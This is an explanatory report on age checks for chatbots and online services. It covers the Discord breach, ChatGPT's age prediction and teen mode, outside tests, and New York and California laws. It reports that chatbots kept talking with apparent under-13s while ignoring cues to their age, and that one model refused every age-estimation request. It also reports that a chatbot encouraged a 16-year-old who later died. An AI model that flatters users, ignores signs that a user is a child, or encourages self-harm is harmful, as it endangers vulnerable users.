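Discord's statement did not explain why the images were still there or how long it had kept them. Companies that promise to delete documents quickly are usually describing an automated check, which takes seconds. An appeal takes longer because it has to wait for a member of staff and the user may dispute the answer, and support software normally keeps the whole exchange in case the customer writes again. This likely explains why the images remained, though Discord has not confirmed it. The Age Verification Providers Association told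 Ofcom about a breach that closely matches this one, and said the system involved was never designed for sensitive data.

### Appeals as a store of documents

When face scans wrongly reject adults, a service can end up collecting many identity documents. Suppose it scans the faces of a million adults and rejects 5% of them. If a fifth of those 50,000 people appeal with a passport, the service receives 10,000 passports, all from people the rule was not meant to restrict.

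The "challenge age" that Ofcom recommends can increase the number of identity documents that services collect. For example, a service for over-18s might accept a face scan alone only from people who look over 25 and ask everyone else for further evidence, which may be an identity document.

Ofcom also wants more services to offer appeals, with good reason. Of its 32 services, 15 had staff or customer support review disputed results, 15 offered a different method of checking, and two only let users repeat the same check. Only six could say how many appeals had succeeded. Without that number, neither the company nor Ofcom can tell how often the check wrongly rejects adults. A company can count successful appeals without keeping the passports.

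The number of documents an intruder finds depends mostly on how long the company keeps each one. One pornography service told Ofcom that its face-scan provider kept images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media service generally stored its data for 72 hours, and never for more than 30 days. If 1,000 documents arrive each day, a one-hour limit leaves about 40 stored at any moment. A 72-hour limit leaves 3,000 and a 30-day limit leaves 30,000, while a company that never deletes anything has 365,000 after a year. An intruder who goes unnoticed can also copy new documents as they arrive, so even immediate deletion does not eliminate the risk.

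Critics of age checks argue that stored documents will sooner or later leak. The Discord breach supports them, but it is weak evidence against checks that store almost nothing. Two social media services told Ofcom that their users' faces never leave the phone. If that is true, an attack on a support desk could not expose those images. But Ofcom relied on the companies' own descriptions, and users cannot easily verify that a company has deleted their data as promised.

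The industry argues that good providers delete documents at once and that this breach came from a support process. The breach did come from a support process, but that is a weak defence. Any check that makes mistakes needs an appeals process, so a deletion promise that excludes appeals fails the people whose documents the company is most likely to hold. Discord could have referred appeals to a specialist provider that reported only the result and then deleted the document. The provider would still be a target, but it would be built to handle such documents and would have much less to steal.

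Distrust lingered into February 2026, when Discord announced plans to give every account teenage settings by default unless it could establish that the user was an adult. That month, Fortune (2026) covered a controversy over Persona, an identity-checking company that also handles age checks for ChatGPT. The article mentioned the 2025 breach and described Discord's "safety overhaul missteps".

### How far the duties reach AI chatbots

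The Act was not designed for chatbots. Its main duties apply to search engines and to services where users see one another's posts, and a private conversation with a chatbot fits neither description well. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, identifies this as a general problem with age-assurance laws. The clearest exception in Britain is pornography. Ofcom said in January 2025 that the duty on companies publishing their own pornographic content covers certain generative AI tools.

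On 15 June 2026 the government went further, announcing a ban on social media for under-16s that was modelled on Australia's and aimed at the same kinds of platform. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*, reported that morning that the restrictions would extend to chatbots. The government planned to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026 and bring them into force in spring 2027, according to the *Fact sheet* (2026) from DCMS, the department for digital and culture.

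Many adults would not need a new check under the ban, because their account is more than 16 years old, has a credit card attached or uses an email address that has already passed an age check. These exemptions rely on data platforms already hold, and would help much less with chatbots because no ChatGPT account is close to 16 years old.

Children have started using chatbots faster than the law has adapted to them. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, found that children were more likely than adults to use chatbots, and that some children and adults used them for companionship.

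## ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI decides which ChatGPT users are minors partly by analysing how they use the chatbot. It began rolling out this form of age inference, which it calls "age prediction", in January 2026. Users classified as minors get a restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults misclassified as minors can remove the restrictions by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an identity-checking company.

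The plan dates from September 2025, a few weeks after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. OpenAI said at the time that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). OpenAI also warned that it might ask some adults for ID. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the company calling this "a privacy compromise for adults", though one it considered worthwhile.

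### What the system reads and what it changes

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's more recent help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Software can work out a user's active hours from a server log, but it has to process what they wrote to learn their topics. "Usage patterns" is vague enough that it may have included topics from the start.

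OpenAI has not said how it weighs these signals, and each is weak evidence on its own. An account that is inactive during school hours and used for algebra questions at five o'clock could belong to a pupil or a teacher. The system can also class someone as a minor even if they gave an adult's date of birth. If a later prediction suggests that an adult account belongs to a minor, ChatGPT moves the account to the restricted version and emails the owner. OpenAI says that it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information.

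OpenAI launched that version as a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. It limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the chatbot should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The teen version has no advertisements.

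A misclassified adult therefore keeps a working account, so each error costs less than it would under a ban.

Being classed as a teenager can expose more of a person's conversations. If a parent has linked their account to the teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of self-harm, an eating disorder or threats of violence. An OpenAI executive said in an interview that full-time employees review all flagged content before an alert goes out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026).

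### A selfie, an ID or a profile

To leave the teen version, an adult goes through a check run by Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both. If it asks for both, it compares the selfie with the photo on the ID. The user may cover the document number, but the name, date of birth and photo must be visible.

According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the check. OpenAI receives neither, only a date of birth or estimated age and whether Persona has confirmed that the person is an adult. This is better than Discord's arrangement, in which support staff handled the documents themselves. But OpenAI only needs to know whether the person is over 18 to apply the rule, and a full date of birth reveals much more than that. Seven days is also long for a check that software can finish in seconds. One provider described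 to Ofcom kept its images for an hour at most.

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. Users who dislike being profiled can end it by showing their face or a document; otherwise it continues. Verification is not available for every account, but users who can't verify can object by writing to OpenAI's privacy address. OpenAI does not promise on its help page that verifying will delete the conversations and usage records it used for the prediction.

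The selfie check works least well for young adults, who are the most likely to need it. The system may well flag a 19-year-old student for writing like a 17-year-old, and the student probably looks like one too. Face scans are least certain near the age limit, so young adults are also the most likely to fail one and have to show an ID.

Some minors may also have to provide evidence of their age. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* covers cases where ChatGPT moves a teenager to the adult version by mistake. Parents cannot verify their child's age, so the teenager has to complete the check to keep the protections for minors.

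### Missed minors and flagged adults

OpenAI has not said how accurate the system was in testing, as The Next Web noted in August. The main public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, and about 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors a week would be getting the adult version.

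The figure mattered because OpenAI was preparing an "adult mode". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the mode would allow lewd text conversations but no explicit images, audio or video. OpenAI's wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed it, and the company postponed the launch indefinitely.

OpenAI has published no matching figure for adults wrongly classed as minors, but both numbers are needed. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, and its model catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The model would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people flagged would be adults. It would also miss 10,000 minors.

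A model of this kind typically scores each account on how likely its owner is to be a minor, and the company chooses the score above which it acts. The table shows the effect of moving that threshold without improving the model. The middle row is the example above. The other two rows assume that minors' and adults' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
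|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |
| Middle | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| High | 73,000 | 27,000 | 9,000 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 17,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or about two adults for each extra minor. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches only 7,000 more minors and flags another 90,000 adults, or about 13 for each extra minor. The ratio rises because the last minors to be caught are those who behave most like adults. Every adult in the fourth column then has to choose between the teen version and an age check by Persona.

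Two of the example's assumptions are close to the reported figures for ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users in September 2026, so 100 million minors would be roughly 10% of users. A 12% miss rate is also close to the example's 10%. The example's 5% error rate for adults is a guess. At ChatGPT's size, each percentage point of that error would put about nine million adults in the teen version.

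Minors may make up less than 10% of the users whose age ChatGPT has to predict, since many teenagers give their real age when they sign up. If half of the minors in the example did so, adults would make up half of the people flagged instead of a third.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that, after the rollout, some adults complained that the system had tagged them as teenagers and saw having to verify their age as an invasion of privacy. Complaints can't establish how often the system mislabels adults, because people who never notice the restrictions don't complain. OpenAI could use data it already has to publish a minimum number, by counting the flagged users whom Persona later confirmed as adults. The true number would be higher, since some adults will put up with the teen version instead of verifying their age.

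### A week of pretending to be 13

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's-media group Common Sense Media, ran the most direct outside test of the system. Its testers registered accounts as adults and then tried to get ChatGPT to identify them as teenagers. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that they sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, on subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version.

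The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot's replies reflected this, with one beginning "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but the accounts stayed classed as adult. ChatGPT never asked any of the institute's testers to verify their age.

This is hard to reconcile with the reported 12%. If the system caught 88% of minors, accounts whose users kept saying they were 13 should have been among the easiest to catch. The reported rate may describe accounts with months of history, while the testers' accounts were days old. The testers may also have behaved like adults in ways the system could detect, such as working office hours. The institute's report does not give the number of accounts in this test, so the result cannot be converted into an error rate.

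Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to use the safer version when it has incomplete information, because a week-old account provides very little. A stated adult age appears to be enough to keep a new account in the adult version until other evidence builds up.

The test also suggests that the chatbot and the age predictor work separately. The language model that wrote the reply had plainly processed the words "I am 13", but it passed nothing to whatever decides the account's status. OpenAI may have intended this, since a predictor that uses only "general topics" gathers less information about people than one that searches each message for personal facts, and a single sentence is easy to fake or misread (a parent might type it on a child's behalf). But ignoring the sentence does little for users' privacy if the company already stores it.

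The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the product improves. The institute takes money from the AI industry, including from some of the companies it evaluates, but says this does not affect its findings. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general made a similar request in September 2026, seeking a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT. If OpenAI had to exclude minors, an adult wrongly flagged as a minor would lose the service until they verified their age, and many more adults would presumably send Persona a selfie or an ID.

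### Chatbots that guess a child's age and carry on

Other chatbots show the same gap between recognising a child and acting on it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity could recognise children under 13 from text alone, and whether they then stopped the conversation. All five companies bar children that young, although Google lets them use Gemini with a parent's consent.

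The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and added sets for teenagers and adults. Some of the children's prompts stated an age, a birthday or a school grade. Others only hinted at an age, through a television programme or a sum from the maths syllabus for that age. After each prompt, the researchers asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was. They ended each conversation by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot had cut the user off. They ran 1,050 conversations in all.

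The table gives the share of answers that correctly placed the child under 13.

| Child's age | After one hint | After six hints | After stating their age, birthday or grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% | 92% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% | 95% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% | 96% |

The chatbots could use a plain statement of age and could often identify a very young child, but six hints from an 11-year-old were of almost no help to them. They did better with older users, placing teenagers in the right group 78% of the time after one hint and adults 79%. Those figures probably overstate how well they would enforce an age limit of 18, because the adult prompts included salary negotiations and dinner for a family of four, which few people would mistake for a 17-year-old's concerns. An 18-year-old in the last year of school would be much harder to classify.

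In 720 conversations with supposed children, no chatbot stopped the conversation. Two replies suggested talking to a trusted adult, but neither mentioned parental consent. The researchers describe the pattern as "willful ignorance", partly because the chatbots guessed an age more readily when the user seemed older. Meta AI answered young children in childish language while estimating that they were over 20. Companies could conceivably have a legal motive, since a chatbot that says "you are nine" comes close to giving its maker the "actual knowledge" on which the US children's privacy law depends. But companies also train models to avoid guessing personal traits, which could produce the same pattern.

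The researchers ran every conversation without logging in, so OpenAI's age prediction had no account to assess. In any case, that system is meant to identify users under 18. The study shows what the language models could detect and how the chatbots responded.

The study also shows that a chatbot could act on a user's likely age with little extra work. The researchers instructed Google's Gemini 3 model to track the user's likely age and end the chat if it became confident that the user was under 13. The chatbot ended 59 of 60 conversations in which a child stated their age. It ended only six of the 72 in which a child gave a single hint, all six with five-year-olds. In the longer conversations, it ended every child's chat before the researchers asked it for an age a fourth time.

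In this design, the chatbot reported its estimate of the user's age, its confidence and its reasons to an administrator with every exchange. A company that deployed it in that form would hold these reports on every user, including adults, along with the personal details that supported each guess. Storing only the final decision would protect privacy better, but the company could not then explain a mistake to the person affected.

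### Estimating age from a voice

Young children tend to talk to chatbots instead of typing, so a company may want to estimate their age from their voice. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia on this task in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*. They gave the models recordings of 278 American children aged 5 to 11 and asked whether each speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18 and how old they were.

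Depending on the model and the recording, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers placed a child over 13. Every model tested on both six-second and 30-second clips did worse on the shorter ones. Google's and OpenAI's models each placed more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds over 13 when given transcripts of the 30-second recordings, compared with 11.6% and 2.5%, respectively, when given the audio. A company could therefore reduce its errors by analysing voices, but it would have to collect data on a physical trait.

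Three faults occurred during the work, and none triggered a warning. First, a software library garbled the recordings before they reached Google's model, which still described mature adult voices and estimated an average age of 36.8 for children who averaged 7.4. Second, OpenAI retired the model under test, and its replacement refused all 924 requests to say whether a child was over 13, so any accuracy figure for the old model was no longer useful. Third, in 3.2% of paired answers, models contradicted themselves by saying that a speaker was over 18 but not over 13.

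When a model refuses to estimate a user's age, the product still has to treat that user as a child or an adult. On the short clips, OpenAI's older model was wrong in 42.5% of the answers it gave. Counting every refusal as a child lowered the error rate to 14.7%, while counting every refusal as an adult raised it to 80.1%. OpenAI's stated policy for ChatGPT is the cautious one, which treats these users as children. It would also treat every adult whom the model refused to assess as a child, but the study could not measure this effect because all the speakers were children.

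Stewart and colleagues tested general models through developer interfaces, not the predictor inside ChatGPT, so the error rates they measured do not apply to it. The risk of silent failure probably does, since any age predictor depends on software and models that change. Regular tests on volunteers of known age could reveal such a failure.

### What else the same text reveals

The signals used to predict age reveal more than age. The hours when someone is active suggest their time zone and whether they work nights. A question about a school syllabus may reveal their state or country, and their usual topics can include their illness, their divorce or their immigration case. A model learns to predict age from examples labelled with ages. Someone who labelled the same accounts by income or religion could train a model to predict those, as far as the data allowed.

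A general language model can infer personal details without being retrained. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* got its age estimates by asking, "How old do you think I am and why?" A company could just as easily ask the model where the user lives.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer details such as their location, income and sex. About 85% of its first guesses agreed with those of people who had studied the same profiles, though this figure does not measure how often either matched the truth. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" was enough to suggest Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane.

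Identity is harder to infer than location, but newer models can sometimes infer it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses language models to match pseudonymous accounts with other profiles of the same person. When 90% of its proposed matches were correct, the method found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. ChatGPT conversations are often more candid than public posts, and OpenAI usually already has an email address for the account.

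OpenAI's parental alerts infer health information from conversation, though not very reliably. The Youth AI Safety Institute set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents and had testers discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts start only about three hours after the accounts are linked, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. On an older account, testers sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first of these prompts.

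The institute suspects that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how alarming any one message is. If so, the alerts, like age prediction, work better the longer OpenAI keeps and analyses a person's conversations. This is a weakness because a company that wants to protect a 15-year-old in crisis has a reason to keep more of what that teenager writes.

Contracts and privacy law can limit what a company infers about its users, but outsiders have few ways to check whether it complies. OpenAI says it uses the age data it gets from Persona only as its privacy policy describes. Advertising gives it a reason to infer more about users, and it already uses the age prediction to help decide who sees advertisements. A tester with a few accounts can find out whether ChatGPT has classed those accounts as belonging to teenagers, because the product changes, but OpenAI could also estimate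 users' income without any visible change. California has chosen to have the user's phone supply an age range, which would let OpenAI apply the teen settings without analysing anyone's conversations for age.

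## New York's chatbot law and California's device age signal

From 1 January 2027, New York will require chatbot companies to check a user's age before offering features that the state considers unsafe for minors. Companies can avoid the checks by removing those features for everyone. California's device law, AB 1043, starts the same day, according to *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026). The California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age at set-up and pass an age range to apps, but users don't have to prove the age they enter. New York's checks should be more reliable than California's, but they will require more evidence about users. California's system collects very little evidence, though it shares the age range widely.

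### The twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. The text the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The law exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer-service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other topics.

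The table groups the twelve features and gives the likely loss to adults if a company removed them for everyone.

| What the chatbot may not do with minors | What adults would lose |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has feelings | Role play and interactive fiction |
| Claim a personal, professional or authority role | Companions, coaches and tutors |
| Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals | A frank view of a draft or a plan |
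| Ask about the user's feelings unprompted | Check-ins that some lonely people value |
| Use health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory of an illness or a family situation |
| Produce sexually explicit material | Erotic writing |
| Flatter the user; mislead minors about being a machine; promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encourage secrecy or isolation; put engagement ahead of safety | Little or nothing |
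| Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies | Depends on the regulations |

The limit on memory is itself a privacy rule, but it is narrower than Hochul suggested. She said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The text forbids using such information after 12 hours but does not forbid storing it.

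Several of the prohibitions are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

### Who counts as a minor

The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the company actually knows to be under 18. A company cannot avoid the law by never asking users' ages, however, because it must withhold the features unless it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, most other companion-chatbot laws protect minors only where the company "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is one.

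The actual-knowledge standard and the duty to check everyone can be read together, although the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the bill, objects that they conflict. If a permitted check wrongly passes a 16-year-old, the company has used a proper method and does not know that the user is a minor, so it appears to have complied despite the check's mistake.

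Self-declaration counts only when users say they are minors. The company must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. Two ID checks would therefore qualify if an outside provider ran one of them and withheld the user's name. These terms apply until 25 January, when age-assurance rules under another New York law, the SAFE for Kids Act, take effect. Those rules do require a method that works without government ID.

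Companies may use the information they collect for an age check only for that check, and must delete it immediately after each attempt unless another law or regulation requires them to keep it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) would also have let injured people sue, with a presumption that the chatbot had contributed to the harm, but legislators dropped that provision. Companies therefore have one less reason to keep a record of each user for their own defence, though families can still sue under other laws.

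### Removing a feature for everyone

A company that offers none of the twelve features does not need to know anyone's age. If it wants to keep teenage customers, it has to build the restricted chatbot anyway, as OpenAI has done for ChatGPT, so giving the same version to adults would take little extra engineering. But adults who wanted the features would lose them, and the company would lose the income they bring in. Removing them would change a homework helper little but might leave a companion app company with no product. General assistants are somewhere in between, and their makers may be least willing to give up memory, because without it someone managing diabetes would have to explain the condition again every day.

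Companies can also turn the features off by default and check the ages only of users who ask for them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed this for social media feeds in its *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025). S9051B seems to allow it for chatbots, since a company needs an age check only before it provides a feature. In Britain, social media services that asked for proof of age only when someone tried to open adult material checked at most about 16% of their users over five months. The share could be higher for a chatbot if users needed an age check to turn on memory. A company could lower the share by removing flattery and encouragement of secrecy for everyone, which few adults would miss, and checking ages only for role play or erotic writing.

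A company can switch off a chatbot's memory and filter out most sexual content, but developers have reduced flattery in language models without eliminating it. If the attorney general treated each flattering reply to a user whose age hadn't been checked as a violation, a company might check ages to protect itself, even after trying to remove flattery. But the law refers to "design features", so a court might excuse occasional lapses.

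### Error limits and records under SAFE for Kids

The SAFE for Kids Act restricts personalised social media feeds and night-time notifications for under-18s who lack a parent's consent. Its rules matter for chatbots because S9051B adopts the age-check methods that they permit. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the maximum share of minors that a method may wrongly pass as adults. (The rules call this the false positive rate, but for a check that looks for minors these are false negatives.)

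| Age | Maximum share passed as adults |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% |
| 8–13 | 1% |
| 14–15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

Each method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it. Britain and Australia set no comparable figures. Tech Policy Press's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* criticises New York's rules for setting no limit on the share of adults wrongly classed as minors. Auditors must measure that error, but a method cannot fail because of it.

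As a rough calculation, suppose the errors of a face scan follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, which is better than the best algorithms achieved on teenagers in the US government's 2024 tests. To pass no more than 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, the company would have to set the minimum estimated age at a little over 21. About four in five 18-year-olds would then fail, along with about one in twelve 25-year-olds. Those who failed would need another check or have to go without the feature.

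The limits also apply to each method separately. If two methods each pass 15% of 17-year-olds, and someone who fails one can appeal using the other, up to 28% could get through, assuming the errors are independent. Inconclusive results do not count towards the error limits. If every method a company offers gives an inconclusive result, the company may presume that the user is an adult unless it knows otherwise. Auditors must record how often results are inconclusive, but the company does not have to publish their reports.

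An accredited third party must certify each age-check method every year. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* says companies must keep the test results for at least ten years. For at least five years, they must also keep a record of each attempt to check a user's age, including the date, the method that succeeded and the user's age status (for example, "adult, face scan, 3 February"). They must delete or de-identify the evidence itself, such as a passport scan, immediately after use, according to Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for KIDS Act*.

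Such a log is much less dangerous to lose than a folder of passports. Unlike a bare "over 18", it also records how the company established someone's age. But it still links an age check to an account for five years. S9051B doesn't make clear whether chatbot companies that use the same methods must also keep these records. If they must, the exception to S9051B's deletion rule would let them keep the log.

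### How California's signal works

California enacted AB 1043 in 2025 and amended it on 10 September 2026 through AB 1856, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). The signal works as follows:

1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system asks for the birth date or age of the device's primary user. The person who enters it should be an adult, or the parent or guardian of a child who will use the device.
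2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four ranges: under 13, 13–15, 16–17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the range from the operating system or the app store.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal, and the developer must use the range to comply with other laws.

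The signal gives an app's developer the user's age range, but no name, document or birth date. Every app in a covered store must request it, even a calculator or torch app that has no use for it. The developer of a chatbot that only needs to check whether users are 18 or older also receives which of three age groups a child belongs to. Developers may repeat the request periodically, and one who did so every month and saw a user move from 13–15 to 16–17 could work out the month and year of the user's birth. The law forbids unnecessary requests and limits sharing, but users cannot easily find out what a developer has inferred.

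Nobody verifies the age entered at set-up. If a 14-year-old sets up a second-hand phone as an adult's, it will signal to every app that the user is an adult. An adult who enters the wrong year could get children's settings in every app. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong signal. Otherwise, negligent violations carry penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child, and intentional violations up to $7,500.

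A developer must disregard the signal if it already has "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different. The law's examples involve information from an account holder, such as a parent who sets up a child's profile on a streaming service. The law does not specify whether a chatbot user's statement "I'm 13" or the output of an age-prediction model would count. A company that prefers not to know its users' real ages therefore has a reason to stop inferring them, which would protect privacy but leave more false entries in place.

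On a shared device, the signal describes only the primary user. If a family tablet is registered to a parent, apps will treat a child who borrows it as an adult, and the law imposes no liability for that. Registering the tablet to the child would give the parent the child's settings. AB 1856 exempts operating systems whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify them, which covers most versions of Linux. This exempts volunteer developers from having to provide the signal, but apps on their systems may not receive one.

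Two further gaps may affect more people. For devices set up before 2027, the operating system only has to offer, by July, a way to enter an age, and owners do not have to use it. The law also covers apps but not websites, so a chatbot receives no signal about a child who uses it only in a browser. An earlier version of AB 1856 would have covered browsers and websites, but legislators removed that part.

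### Checks on the device and checks on the service

*Age Verification Architecture* (Knodel, Scalone and colleagues, 2026) compares places where an age check can happen. The paper is a draft with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It evaluates each method by whether it works and how much privacy people lose. It counts whether people can use a method as part of whether it works, since a check that requires a passport cannot assess someone who doesn't have one.

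| | Check by the chatbot service in New York | Signal from the device in California |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Face scan, document, account history or another permitted method | An age typed in at set-up |
| Who receives it | The service or its provider | The operating system provider |
| What other companies learn | Nothing, unless someone shares it | Every app learns one of four ranges |
| How a child gets past it | By deceiving a tested check | By one false entry, or on someone else's device |
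| Adults affected | Those who want a restricted feature | Everyone who sets up a new device |

The draft places self-declaration at the low end for both intrusion on privacy and accuracy. An age that a parent enters is similar on both. A parent has less reason to lie than a child, but parents in Australia helped some children get round the social media ban. Parents can also be absent or abusive, and Knodel and colleagues point out that some children are wards of the state.

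Device makers present on-device age checks as better for privacy because the data stays on the device. Knodel and colleagues argue that such checks also concentrate power in a few companies, which could encourage more apps to ask for age or start signalling other traits. Checks run by individual services spread that power more widely but create more places from which documents can leak. If many services accept the same reusable proof of age, they may also be able to track a person from one service to another.

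New York's rules protect people physically in the state, so a company that applies them only there must also locate all its users. Applying the same rules nationwide would avoid this but would subject residents of other states to rules their legislatures never passed.

New York's law would probably not let a company rely on California's signal to unlock the restricted features. An "18 and over" signal is based on a typed-in age, and New York accepts users' own word about their age only when they say they are minors. A company could still use an "under 18" signal to keep the features off without collecting more data. If it checked only users whose devices identified them as adults, it would avoid asking children for face scans or documents.

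### What the Supreme Court has allowed

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a trade association for the pornography industry challenged a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state's power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age. The Court treated the burden on adults as incidental because their right to see the material does not include a right to avoid an age check.

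For that reason, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued for strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content. Under that standard, Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

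New York's ban on sexually explicit chatbot output for minors is close to what the Court upheld. The state's limits on opinions and fictional characters are much further from it, because children generally have a right to receive such speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. New York can argue that adults can use every feature after an age check that requires no ID. Opponents can reply that parental controls would burden adults less.

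Industry groups have already raised constitutional objections to the SAFE for Kids rules. NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* argues that such laws are "categorically unconstitutional". *Paxton* weakens that claim for age checks in general, but the Court did not consider personalised feeds. California's signal may be easier to defend because adults only have to enter an age, though opponents could object to sharing the signal with every app.

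### The federal GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would go further than either state by barring minors from AI companions. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the bill as introduced required "commercially reasonable" age verification for all users of AI chatbots and set fines of up to $100,000 per violation. It required companies to verify users again periodically, so they would have to keep the evidence or collect it repeatedly. It had no exception for parental consent and no way to appeal errors.

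In New York, a company can avoid age checks by changing its product, but under the GUARD Act it could not, because excluding only minors requires checking every user's age.

The bill had not become law by late October 2026, when LaCasse described the states as acting "in lieu of federal action". The House passed a package of child-safety measures in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, including measures on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

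### The arguments over the state laws

Bereaved parents have been prominent in the case for regulating chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. When Hochul signed S9051B, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died after long conversations with a chatbot. Hochul said he had told the chatbot, but not his parents, of his intentions, and that it had encouraged him.

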